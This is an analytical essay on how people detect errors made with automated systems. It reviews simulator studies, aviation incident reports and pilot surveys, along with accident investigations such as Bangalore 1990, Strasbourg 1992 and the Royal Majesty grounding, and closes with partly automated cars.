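These experiments don't separate the factors that matter to the argument about automation, because they either held them constant or changed several at once. The 1999 experiment compared an aid with no aid, but the aid never acted by itself and the gauges responded equally fast in both groups, so it isolates how having advice affects how well people monitor. The A320 experiment involved much more autonomy, but also more connections between systems and different displays.

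The two experiments with a wrongly set descent mode differed in how soon the error affected the flight path. On the landing approach, the aircraft departed from its path within seconds, and two of 12 pilots noticed in time. In cruise, the aircraft behaved normally until it reached the point of descent, and four of 20 pilots corrected the mode by then. The similar rates are weak evidence about the effect of delay, because the pilots in cruise had longer to check the display, while those on approach had a clearer sign from the aircraft's behaviour. The groups were also small, so four out of 20 is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

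A better test would give the same pilots the same wrong mode in four conditions. The pilot would select the mode in two of them, and the automation would switch to it in the other two. In each pair, the aircraft would respond at once in one condition and after a minute in the other. Pilots would always have the same time to recover, counted from the aircraft's first unusual movement. If autonomy by itself makes errors harder to catch, pilots should do worse with the automatic change at both delays. If the problem is mainly slow feedback, the delay should matter much more than whether the pilot or the automation made the change.

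Such an experiment would still have to create failures often enough to study. The 1999 aid failed once every five or six minutes, and the flight with eye-tracking had ten events in an hour. Frequent failures probably make people more suspicious than they would be at work, so experiments may underestimate how often people miss a rare one. But frequent events also leave less time to check each change, which could make performance worse than on an ordinary flight. The percentages measure how often people erred once a researcher had created a problem. Converting them into errors per flight would require knowing how often such problems arise in service.

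## Incident reports from conventional and automated aircraft

Pilots' incident reports describe problems that arose on ordinary flights, whereas in a simulator the researcher decides what goes wrong. In the United States, many of these reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up in 1975. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. In the 1998 thesis, which later became a journal paper with Sarter, Alexander used these reports to test whether automation leads to more errors of omission.

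### The sample

Alexander searched incidents from May 1996 back to January 1988 for passenger flights on 11 types of aircraft, six highly automated and five conventional. Most types belonged to pairs of similar size and routing, such as the Boeing 737-200 and the later 737-300, so that each pair differed mainly in automation. The exceptions were the Boeing 757 and 767, which were both automated and had only each other as a match. They supplied 52 of the 121 reports from automated aircraft.

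Of the 1,091 reports that fitted this profile, Alexander kept 245. The rest included reports of bird strikes and deliberate violations, and complaints about things like poor airport lighting. Alexander also dropped many because the reporter hadn't explained how the error was noticed. Two researchers classified each remaining report separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

In one report, a captain cleared to descend to 8,000 feet accidentally entered 3,000, an error of commission. In another, a captain climbing to 10,000 feet was distracted by the first officer and forgot to level off, an error of omission. About two-thirds of the incidents were departures from the assigned altitude or course.

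### No rise in omissions

The results did not show a larger share of omissions on automated aircraft. Alexander had predicted one because these aircraft have systems that can act without a command, and pilots may fail to step in.

| Aircraft | Errors | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 90 | 42 (46.7%) | 48 (53.3%) |
| Automated | 155 | 65 (41.9%) | 90 (58.1%) |

The share of omissions was about 5 percentage points lower on automated aircraft. If the reports were a random sample, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 18 points lower to 8 points higher. This makes a large rise unlikely but allows a moderate one, such as from 47% to 55%. Alexander also separately analyzed errors in controlling the flight path, the task the flight management system is mostly used for, and again found no significant difference.

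The numbers also don't support Leveson's statement that omissions are the dominant form of error on advanced aircraft. Commissions outnumbered omissions on both kinds of aircraft, and by a slightly wider margin on the automated ones.

This comparison has totals of 90 reports from conventional aircraft and 155 from automated ones, but the sample had 124 and 121. Alexander may have counted the 34 reports from the MD-80 as automated here, which would account exactly for the difference, although the thesis lists that aircraft as conventional. The thesis does not explain the discrepancy.

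The grouping probably doesn't change the conclusion. Moving the MD-80 reports back to the conventional group would give automated aircraft a significantly higher share of omissions only if four or fewer of the 34 were omissions. At the overall rate, about 15 would be. Another table in the thesis lists 92 errors on conventional aircraft, more than the 90 above, so it seems to use the original grouping. Omissions make up 39 of those 92 errors and 38 of the 92 on automated aircraft.

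### What counted as an omission

The comparison tests the argument only roughly because it counted omitted steps and failures to intervene in one category. Alexander suggests one possible reason for the result, which is that pilots of older aircraft do more by hand and so have more steps to forget. Automation might have prevented some omitted steps and added about as many failures to intervene, leaving the total the same.

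Most of the omissions look like forgetting. Inattention contributed to 87% of them, compared with 54% of commissions. Interruptions, for example by a flight attendant, led to 20 of the lapses and none of the slips.

The classification may also have hidden some of the errors that the argument predicts. In one report, a captain abandoned a landing below 100 feet with the flight directors, which display steering cues, switched off. In those conditions the automation disconnects the system that controls engine power. The captain didn't know this and did not re-engage the system, so the engines stayed at full thrust and the aircraft went too fast. The captain failed to act because of an indirect mode change, which closely matches the kind of error Woods and colleagues had in mind.

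Alexander presents this case as an error of knowledge, which is a kind of mistake, and the thesis treats mistakes as errors of commission. The researchers decided separately whether each report involved an omission or a commission, so they may have counted this one as an omission. But they counted 101 lapses and 107 omissions, which suggests they seldom classified a mistake as an omission. If so, they would usually have counted a failure to intervene as a commission when it came from a false belief about the mode.

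A more precise test would use the same reports to count omitted steps separately from failures to intervene on each kind of aircraft, and to record whether the automation had changed mode by itself before each error.

### Who noticed the errors

Alexander could tell who noticed 224 of the errors. Of these, air traffic controllers caught 52.7%, the pilot who made the error 24%, the other pilot 18.8%, and other people on the ground 4.5%. Controllers caught more than half of the omissions and more than half of the commissions.

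Pilots often file a report because a controller has seen a violation and they want protection from a penalty. If a pilot corrects a wrong altitude before the aircraft reaches it, there is no violation and little reason to file a report. The reports therefore don't show that controllers are better than pilots at noticing errors.

Pilots find some of their own errors very hard to detect, though. A pilot who hears "eleven thousand" when the controller said "ten thousand" will set 11,000 feet and see the aircraft level off there, as expected. The feedback is fast and accurate, but the expectation is wrong, as it was for the nurses who worked from incorrect medication cards. The controller knows what the instruction was, and the other pilot may have heard it correctly, so either might notice the error.

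Alexander expected pilots to miss nearly all their own omissions, but they caught 24% of them and 18% of their own commissions, a difference that was not significant. Pilots caught 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors, while controllers caught six. Alexander suggests that pilots who are unsure of a solution keep checking whether it worked. Pilots applying a familiar rule don't have that doubt, and they caught only three of 29 rule-based errors.

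### How pilots noticed them

For errors that someone on board caught, the reports often state what gave the error away. The table covers 38 omissions and 52 commissions.

| What revealed the error | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 50.0% | 28.8% |
| Outcome of an action, apart from the aircraft's behaviour | 15.8% | 32.7% |
| Check prompted by a suspicion | 15.8% | 19.2% |
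| The aircraft's behaviour or displays | 10.5% | 15.4% |
| Something that blocked the action | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Alarm | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Some errors were detected through an outcome other than the aircraft's behaviour, as when a pilot changed the wrong radio channel and noticed that the active one had gone quiet. The share of commissions detected this way was about twice the share of omissions. This fits Leveson's suggestion that people look for the result of something they have just done, which leaves omissions to be found at the next routine check.

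The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. Alexander found no significant difference between the two columns as a whole. The 21-point gap for routine checks would just reach significance by itself (interval about 1 to 41 points), but it is the largest of six gaps and nobody singled it out in advance.

The table also leaves out 30 of the 120 errors for which Alexander reports a cue, including 14 of the 16 that alarms revealed. If all 14 were omissions, the share of omissions revealed by alarms would be 15 of 52, or 29%, instead of 3%. The difference matters for design because an alarm can alert a pilot who has no reason to look for an error.

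The argument about automation is largely about how long errors go unnoticed, but the reports don't record this either. Alexander infers from the importance of routine checks that pilots found their omissions late. That is plausible, but a routine check can come ten seconds or half an hour after an omission.

### Errors by the pilot who is not flying

The two kinds of aircraft differed most clearly in which pilot made the errors. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot flying controls the flight path alone. On an automated one, the other pilot often enters data into the flight management system, and many airlines require that pilot to set the target altitude. Alexander therefore expected the other pilot to make more errors on automated aircraft, and found that this was the case.

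Where responsibility was clear from the reports, the pilot not flying made 10 errors on conventional aircraft and 33 on automated ones. Alexander tested these counts as if the two groups were the same size. The thesis also gives them as 13% and 26% of errors, which implies totals of about 77 and 127. With those totals, the difference is 13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 24. This is still statistically significant, but the difference is smaller than it appears from the raw counts.

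Most of the increase was in errors of commission. The table with 92 errors in each group divides them as follows:

| Who made the error | Omissions, conventional | Omissions, automated | Commissions, conventional | Commissions, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot not flying | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| Pilot flying | 33 | 31 | 45 | 33 |
| Both | 39 | 38 | 53 | 54 |

The totals in the bottom row hardly differ between conventional and automated aircraft. Automation seems to have moved data entry, and the errors of commission that come with it, from the pilot flying to the pilot not flying. The fall in these errors among pilots flying was not significant, so it may not offset the rise among pilots not flying as closely as the totals suggest.

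Alexander also predicted that pilots would find it harder to notice each other's errors on automated aircraft, because one pilot can change the system's settings without the other seeing. But in the reports, the pilot who had not made the error caught seven errors on conventional aircraft and 26 on automated ones. Extra displays of the target altitude may have helped. Alexander also considers the possibility that the second pilot noticed these errors later, after a violation had occurred, so more of them led to reports.

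An earlier study by Degani, Chappell and Hayes found a similar advantage for automated aircraft. According to Alexander, they examined 371 altitude deviations in the same reporting system. Crews detected roughly 100 of the 186 deviations on automated aircraft and 70 of the 185 on conventional ones. Controllers detected most of the others.

### Which errors reach the database

Suppose crews of an older aircraft make 100 omissions and 400 commissions in a year. They catch most commissions at once and report only 3% of all commissions, compared with 10% of omissions. The database receives reports of 10 omissions and 12 commissions, so omissions make up 45% of the reports but only 20% of the errors.

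Now suppose that crews of a newer aircraft make 200 omissions and 400 commissions, but better displays help them correct more omissions before a violation occurs, and they report only 5% of the omissions. The database again receives reports of 10 omissions and 12 commissions, even though automation has doubled the number of omissions.

In general, for each kind of aircraft,

**reported omissions / reported commissions = (omissions / commissions) × (chance of reporting an omission / chance of reporting a commission)**

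Alexander's comparison tests the argument only if the last ratio is about the same for both kinds of aircraft, and it may not be. If crews on automated aircraft catch more altitude deviations themselves, they may also prevent more of them from becoming violations. Alexander similarly suggests that pilots who supervise automation instead of flying by hand may be better able to detect their omissions.

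The same selection probably explains why the sample contained 101 lapses and 94 mistakes but only 49 slips. Pilots tend to notice slips quickly and correct them before anything reportable happens. Errors of commission are therefore probably even more common in flight than in the database, so these reports are even weaker evidence that omissions dominate. But the database also lacks errors that nobody noticed. Failures to intervene may be common among these, because an unwanted mode can end before it causes visible trouble.

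Later work on European pilots supports the concern about selection. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports, found that the number of reports depended on the type of failure. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce for incidents caused by poor decisions.

The reports also do not show how many flights each kind of aircraft made, so even a representative sample could show only the mix of errors, not their rate. If pilots made half as many errors of each kind on one aircraft as on another, the percentage of omissions would be the same for both.

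For reasons like these, the FAA advises against using ASRS data to determine distributions or trends, though it considers the data very effective for identifying hazards. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Reporters write from memory, and few have any training in psychology, so researchers often have to infer what a pilot believed at the time.

A few reports can still show how an error unfolds. *Altitude deviations* used ten pilots' accounts of errors in automated altitude changes to examine how the cockpit works as an error-tolerant system and how that system occasionally breaks down. This kind of analysis doesn't depend on how often pilots report each kind of error.

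### Automation surprises in 2012

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied only incidents where the automation did something the pilots had not expected. They found 234 such surprises in 558 ASRS reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. The sample has no comparison group of conventional aircraft, but it shows more clearly how errors with automation develop.

In 170 cases, the aircraft's behaviour surprised the crew. In 21 of these, the crew noticed a change in the controls before the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially. In the other 149, or 64% of all the surprises, they noticed only afterwards. Just ten reports described an unexpected mode change that the crew noticed as such. This agrees with Woods and Sarter's observation that crews tend to discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the mode display.

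Trippe and Mauro could identify the source of the surprise in 213 cases. In 140 of them (66%), it was an inappropriate action by a pilot, and in 73 of those 140 the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. The automation or another technical system seems to have triggered 24% of the surprises.

In a typical case, a controller changes the route and the pilot enters the new one incorrectly. The aircraft follows the wrong route, and the crew notices only when it turns in an unexpected direction. As with Degani's cruise control, an analyst could record an error of commission or a failure to intervene, depending on which part of the sequence they examine.

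Cases like this also show delay without autonomy, because the automation delayed the visible effect of the pilot's error but did not choose a mode itself. Trippe and Mauro suggest that problems from earlier phases of flight can lie dormant until the approach, when pilots use the automation heavily. About 55% of the surprises came during arrival and approach, and 13% during cruise. Crews also have more to do and receive more instructions near the airport, so dormant errors are only one possible reason for the difference.

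Pilots were the first to notice the surprise in 78% of cases. Controllers noticed before the crew or at the same time in 20%, a much smaller part than in Alexander's sample. But the figure varied greatly with the type of problem:

| Problem | Controllers noticed first or at the same time |
|---|---|
| Aircraft off its course | 69% |
| Aircraft at the wrong altitude | 36% |
| All surprises | 20% |

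A crew following a wrongly entered route may see its aircraft exactly on course on the navigation display, while a controller with the correct route can see the deviation on radar. Trippe and Mauro recommend displays that show more clearly where the automation will take the aircraft, so pilots can find a wrong entry before the aircraft responds to it. Such a display would shorten the feedback loop without removing any modes or autonomy.

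### Surveys of pilots

Surveys can find incidents that nobody reported. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about moments when they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and estimated that a pilot has such a surprise about three times a year, and one serious enough to report every one to three years. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, so that is about one surprise in 110 flights, a much lower rate than in most simulator experiments.

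Most surprises were harmless, and fewer than 10% put the aircraft in an undesired state. One pilot said that if a pilot enters a new approach when already on the approach, the aircraft may turn back towards the starting point. The pilot understood why this happened but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

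De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to examine how pilots discovered their most recent surprise. Of the 176 who answered, 89% said they noticed it themselves, 7% credited an alerting system and 5% the other pilot. None said a controller had told them, whereas controllers caught more than half of the errors in Alexander's reports.

The contrast comes largely from how each study selected its cases. A pilot who wonders what the automation is doing has already noticed something odd, so asking pilots about surprises will mostly turn up cases they discovered themselves. A report filed after a violation is more likely to describe an error that someone else discovered. Neither percentage estimates how often pilots notice their errors in general, and neither study could include errors that nobody discovered. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that pilots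 may remember, or prefer to remember, the surprises they resolved themselves.

De Boer and Dekker favour the view that surprises come from difficulty making sense of a complex system rather than from excessive trust in automation. Pilots blamed complacency or too much trust for 38 of the 180 surprises they described (21%), and 59% said the surprise had not changed their trust in the automation.

But the cause pilots named most often was a system malfunction, at 63%. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a lack of understanding. They argue that aircraft systems are very reliable and that pilots may call a system broken when it is working as designed. That probably explains some of the answers, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, since Trippe and Mauro traced about a quarter of surprises to the automation or another technical system. Without this interpretation, the survey gives De Boer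 and Dekker's explanation less support, because pilots named a lack of knowledge much less often than a malfunction. Complacent pilots might also be poor judges of their own complacency.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' understanding more directly. They gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire asking them to explain events in which working automation had done something unexpected. The answers of 178 pilots were usable.

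| Event | Pilots who gave only correct explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | 83% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot sets a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| The aircraft does not turn when the pilot selects a new heading just after takeoff | 48% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
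| The aircraft misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand the automation less well as it becomes more complex. Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted which pilots gave good explanations. The first event is easy to understand because a person flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reason. The next two involve rules with no equivalent in manual flight, and the last two depend on calculations in the flight management computer.

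In the last two events on the list, the system was more complex and the computer also did not show pilots the data it was using, so they may have done badly because of the complexity, the lack of information, or both. The experimenters could have separated these explanations by describing the same event to two groups and giving only one group the missing data.

The answers mostly concern diagnosis, the second part of the timing condition. A pilot who can't explain an event in a quiet room probably won't do better during a busy approach. But a crew can sometimes recover without knowing the cause. In the 2012 reports, Trippe and Mauro found that 45% of crews whose actions they could determine switched to flying by hand. The other 55% used automation in the recovery, which works only if the crew understands enough to give it the right instruction.

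## Accident investigations in the air and at sea

Pilots' reports rarely record how long an error went unnoticed. Accident investigators can sometimes work this out to the second, because an airliner's recorders store its speed, its height, some of its modes, and what the crew said.

### Engines at idle near the runway

On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 hit a golf course short of the runway at Bangalore in clear weather. The crash killed 92 of the 146 people on board. The pilot flying by hand was on his first check flight towards becoming a captain, and a supervising captain operated the autopilot panel. The autothrust, which sets engine power, should have held the approach speed of 132 knots. But the aircraft had entered open descent mode, which keeps the engines at idle.

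In open descent, an aircraft keeps its speed by pointing its nose further down. The FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, an account of the accident at Bangalore, explains that a pilot flying by hand has to follow the flight directors to do this. A pilot who instead tries to stay on the normal path to the runway loses speed. In that accident, the speed fell to 106 knots in 26 seconds, or about a knot every second.

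Woods and colleagues counted at least five ways of entering open descent. In two of them, pilots select the mode directly. In the other three, it engages when pilots choose a new altitude in certain circumstances, or when the automation is protecting the aircraft from an unsafe speed. They thought the pilot at Bangalore had chosen a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude set earlier, which made the new choice trigger open descent.

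The judge who led the official inquiry, however, concluded that nobody could identify why the mode had engaged (Bhat, 1990, *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN*). The pilot flying had asked for a descent rate of 700 feet a minute. In comments published with the report, the Indian government said the supervising captain had probably turned the altitude knob instead of the nearby descent-rate knob, setting an altitude of 700 feet.

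The inquiry's findings give the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 36 | The pilot flying asks for a descent of 700 feet a minute |
| 35 | The aircraft is 512 feet above the ground and starts to sink below its path |
| 25 | The aircraft is in open descent by this point |
| 17 | One of the pilots has probably tried to switch off a flight director |
| 10 | Last moment at which full power would prevent the crash |
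| 7 | An automatic protection calls for full power, too late |

Woods and colleagues wrote that the crew discovered what had happened only 10 seconds before impact. That is probably about when the pilots recognised the danger, but they had noticed the mode earlier. The supervising captain told the other pilot that he was descending in "idle/open descent", and they began checking the flight directors. If the mode engaged 35 seconds before impact and they noticed it at least 17 seconds before impact, detection took no more than 18 seconds. They then had about 7 seconds to correct the problem.

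Bhat blamed the pilots for spending this time looking for the cause. They did not need to know it, because pushing the thrust levers fully forward would have worked whatever had triggered the mode. They may also have tried a different correction that failed. Switching off both flight directors would have made the autothrust control the speed again, but switching off only one leaves the engines at idle. Bhat thought a pilot had probably tried to turn off the second director, but that it had stayed on.

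The crew had several sources of feedback. A synthetic voice called out their height at 400, 300 and 200 feet, and an arrow on the speed display showed how fast they were slowing down. But the FAA's *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), a copy of the inquiry's findings, notes that open descent appeared in green rather than red and that no warning sounded when the autothrust reduced power to idle. The thrust levers of an A320 also stay still when the autothrust changes the power, so the pilots could not see or feel the change in the levers.

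Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, lost speed in a similar way at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. It struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. The aircraft had been too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made it start climbing towards an altitude set earlier. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), this put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The change came about 80 seconds before impact, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. For more than half of the remaining time, the speed reading looked reassuring because the aircraft had been too fast and was slowing towards its correct approach speed of 137 knots. It reached that speed at about 500 feet and kept slowing. The crew became aware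 of the problem at about 200 feet, some 16 seconds before impact, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet.

The speed display responded promptly throughout the approach, but for most of a minute its reading fit both a working autothrottle and an inactive one. The pilots could have told which it was from the mode display or the position of the thrust levers.

### Two digits near Strasbourg

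On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 began its final descent towards Strasbourg in the right place, but at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. It hit a mountain just under a minute later, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320's shared display for angles and rates, "33" can mean 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet a minute in another. Later accounts often treat this confusion as the established cause. But in the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the investigating commission could not choose between several explanations:

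| Explanation | Mode the captain thought was active | The commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| He forgot to change from rate to angle | Angle | Quite probable |
| He pressed the wrong button when trying to change | Angle | Quite probable |
| He meant to use rate, but entered the number from his briefing | Rate | Quite probable |
| A fault in the control panel | Angle or rate, depending on the fault | Not very probable |

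If the captain knew the aircraft was in the rate mode but out of habit entered "33", which suited the other mode, he made a mode error without losing mode awareness. In that case, a more prominent mode display might have made no difference.

The commission was much more confident about which mode the aircraft had been in than about why. The surviving recorder did not store whether the crew had selected rate or angle, so investigators simulated both. In angle mode, even the steepest setting, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent of only about 3,050 feet a minute. The recording also contained a small jolt when the descent reached about 2,250 feet a minute. The simulation predicted a jolt at that same speed in rate mode, but at 1,965 feet a minute in angle mode. The commission concluded that the aircraft had almost certainly been in rate mode.

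The crew never corrected the descent, although the displays responded within seconds. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed needle was at the end of its scale and showed amber. The captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast 28 seconds before impact and extended the airbrakes, but did not ask why it was speeding up. Twelve seconds later, he said that they would have to watch that it did not descend. The co-pilot then called out their position relative to the approach track, which probably drew the captain's attention back to steering left and right.

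Both pilots were busy with this because they had turned too tightly and were not yet lined up with the runway. They also left out the height checks that their procedures required at set distances. The first check, due nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, would have shown that the aircraft was about 550 feet too low, but only 18 seconds before impact.

The FAA's copy of *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022), the commission's chapter on causes, criticises the display for giving too weak a warning after an error, though it was suitable for normal flight. The chapter also lists poor communication between the pilots and the lack of a ground proximity warning system. Neither pilot had much experience of the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61, according to the FAA's copy of *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022).

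### A lost satellite signal

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), none of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

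The cable to the satellite antenna came loose 52 minutes into the voyage. The navigation receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading without measuring the effect of wind or current. In a 1997 letter, the NTSB explained that the autopilot's software could not detect this change. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's estimates for about 33 hours.

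The ship had an off-track alarm that compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate. The NTSB (1995) found that the crew had set it to sound when the two differed by 200 metres. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, it was more than 200 metres off course within about a quarter of an hour, but the alarm did not sound because both positions now came from dead reckoning and therefore agreed.

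The mode confusion therefore began between the receiver and the autopilot. In another letter from 1997, the NTSB said that the receiver's data should have included a message showing whether the receiver was using satellites or dead reckoning. The data did mark the satellite position as invalid, but the NTSB found that nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect that either.

The officers had other ways to learn that the displayed position was unreliable. The receiver gave a brief alarm and showed abbreviations for dead reckoning and an invalid satellite position. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land and could have provided an independent position (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). Checking the satellite receiver more often would not have helped an officer who read only the position, since each new estimate would have seemed consistent with the last.

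The officers had also left a depth alarm at zero instead of resetting it to three metres after departure. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* notes that with the correct setting, the alarm would have sounded over two shoals that the ship crossed before running aground. The consequences of this ordinary omission stayed hidden for more than a day.

The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as the probable cause, with poor standards for training and equipment design as contributing factors. Unlike the crews of the three airliners, the officers did not start the sequence of events with a wrong input. They also had much longer to recover. For most of the voyage, the ship was in open water, where being several miles off course did no harm.

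### A steering selector on a tanker

The oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* struck a reef off Cornwall in March 1967 and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. *Mode error*, a short online glossary entry, attributes the accident to the crew assuming that the steering was in manual mode when the selector was in a position that disconnected the wheel.

If this is right, the tanker accident shows that simple devices can cause serious errors. A steering selector has a few positions and stays where someone puts it. Turning the wheel while it is disconnected is an error of commission, like typing text into an editor's command mode. The feedback is that the ship does not turn, which the crew of a large tanker may take some time to notice because such a ship responds slowly even when the steering works.

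This case shows how a simple mode error could contribute to a disaster, but the evidence that it happened here is weak. The entry gives the story in one sentence, without details of who moved the selector, when they moved it or how long the crew took to notice. The selector also cannot be the whole explanation, because in open water the crew would have had time to find that the wheel was disconnected. The accident depended too on whatever had brought the ship so close to the reef.

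### One accident, several labels

The table compares the five accidents. The entries for *Torrey Canyon* rest on the glossary's account alone.

| Accident | First wrong action or mode change | What people then left undone | Feedback | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, 1990 | Probably setting a lower altitude by mistake, which triggered open descent | Restoring engine power in time | Mode and speed displays, spoken heights | At most 18 seconds for the mode, longer for the danger |
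| Strasbourg, 1992 | Probably entering "33" in the rate mode | Checking and stopping the descent | Vertical speed in amber, rising airspeed | Never, in just under a minute |
| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | Loose cable, then a silent change to dead reckoning | Checking the position against another source | Brief alarm, small abbreviations, Loran-C | About 33 hours, after running aground |
| San Francisco, 2013 | Pulling the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD | Adding power or climbing away in time | Mode and speed displays, lever position | A little over a minute |
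| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Turning a disconnected wheel | Reconnecting it in time | The ship did not turn | Unknown |

Each of the three airliner accidents involved an error of commission, or probably did, and a later failure to intervene. At Bangalore, the crew also seems to have omitted a step. They had not set 6,000 feet on the autopilot panel as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The Indian government pointed out that this setting would have prevented the aircraft from entering open descent.

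The judge and the government emphasised different moments. Bhat wrote that the crash resulted from "what the pilots did not do" during 25 seconds. The government accepted that finding but added that the supervising captain had most probably turned the wrong knob. A researcher could therefore classify the accident as an error of omission or of commission and cite the same official document for either.

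Another reason the *Royal Majesty* accident is hard to classify is that it fits two categories. It was a failure to intervene, because the officers did not stop an autopilot that was steering the wrong course. It was also an unprompted miss, because they missed a navigation problem that did not set off the off-track alarm.

These choices can change the totals completely. If an analyst codes the event that set up the wrong mode, Bangalore, Strasbourg and San Francisco are errors of commission and the *Royal Majesty* is a technical fault. If the analyst codes the last chance to prevent the harm, all four are errors of omission, because they are failures to intervene. The second method classifies almost any accident this way if automation was in use and a person could have taken over, so it would show mostly omissions even if people rarely made them in ordinary operation.

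### Errors that did not end in accidents

Investigators study these accidents because nobody recovered in time, so almost every case they study involves late discovery. The accidents show that a person can miss a wrong mode for a minute or a day, but they don't show how long people usually take to notice one.

The Strasbourg commission wrote that pilots in training often confused the rate and angle modes, and that crews generally caught such errors quickly. From reported incidents, it estimated that a mode error went unnoticed for some time about once every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown more than a million hours by the end of 1992, which would imply at least ten such errors, nearly all without an accident. The commission warned that reporting systems always tend to underestimate how often problems occur, so the true number was probably higher.

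Seven weeks before the crash, the captain was flying another A320 when he noticed that it was descending at 5,000 feet a minute and overrode the autopilot. The airline and the manufacturer could not explain the descent. Without the later crash, few people outside the airline would have heard of it, although it is as much evidence of how well pilots notice a bad descent as the accident is.

Tests before an aircraft enters service are also unlikely to reveal rare errors. During the A320's certification, observers recorded 81 crew errors on 50 flights, but found no mode confusion that they could attribute to the new cockpit. If crews made one error that went unnoticed for a long time in every 100,000 flight hours, 50 two-hour flights would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one. Accident investigations can therefore reveal dangers that testing misses, even though they are a poor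 guide to how common those dangers are.

Knowing the outcome also makes the important cue look more obvious than it was. An investigator who knows that the aircraft hit a mountain will look straight at the vertical speed, but the crew saw that reading among many others while trying to line up with the runway. The commission warned that its understanding of events might differ substantially from what people had understood at the time.

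The same caution applies to Bhat's view that looking for the cause of open descent was an unnecessary diversion. Airliners routinely use that mode when descending from cruising altitude, so the pilots could not have known from the mode display alone that they were seconds from crashing. Finding out why an aircraft is in an unexpected mode is often sensible, but it was fatal here because they were so close to the ground.

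Experiments can help correct for hindsight, because the participants don't know what is about to go wrong. In the simulator study where an experimenter secretly triggered a steep descent, most pilots, like the Strasbourg crew, were slow to notice it. This makes it harder to dismiss the crew as unusually careless, although they did leave out required checks.

Recordings from ordinary flights could help with selection bias. Airlines could search them for wrong modes that crews corrected and measure how long each correction took. But the recorders would have to store what the pilots selected as well as how the aircraft moved. The recorder that survived the Strasbourg crash did not store whether the crew had chosen a descent rate or a descent angle, and the one from Bangalore did not store the altitude the crew had selected.

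## Observation of partly automated cars and AI agents in use

Unlike the flight recorder at Strasbourg, some cars now store which driving mode was active and where the driver was looking. This makes it easier to tell whether the driver chose the wrong setting or failed to take over.

### Cars that steer and brake under supervision

Most driving automation on the market is Level 2, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). At this level, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and has to take over whenever the automation can't handle a situation.

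Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode for any road and a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system automatically switches to hands-required mode, which is an indirect mode change.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes another difference in behaviour that drivers are less likely to discover. Below 65 mph, the cruise control can brake for a stationary car. Above 65 mph, it doesn't respond to any stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual doesn't mention the limit, so a driver who has felt the car brake for stopped traffic at 60 mph may expect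 the same at 70.

Different false beliefs about the assistance lead to different errors:

| What the driver wrongly believes | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The assistance is on | The driver leaves out steering or braking, an omission in their own task |
| The assistance is off | The driver acts as if driving by hand, as Degani did on the exit ramp |
| It will brake for a stopped car | The driver fails to intervene |
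| It suits this road or speed | The driver activates it wrongly, an error of commission |

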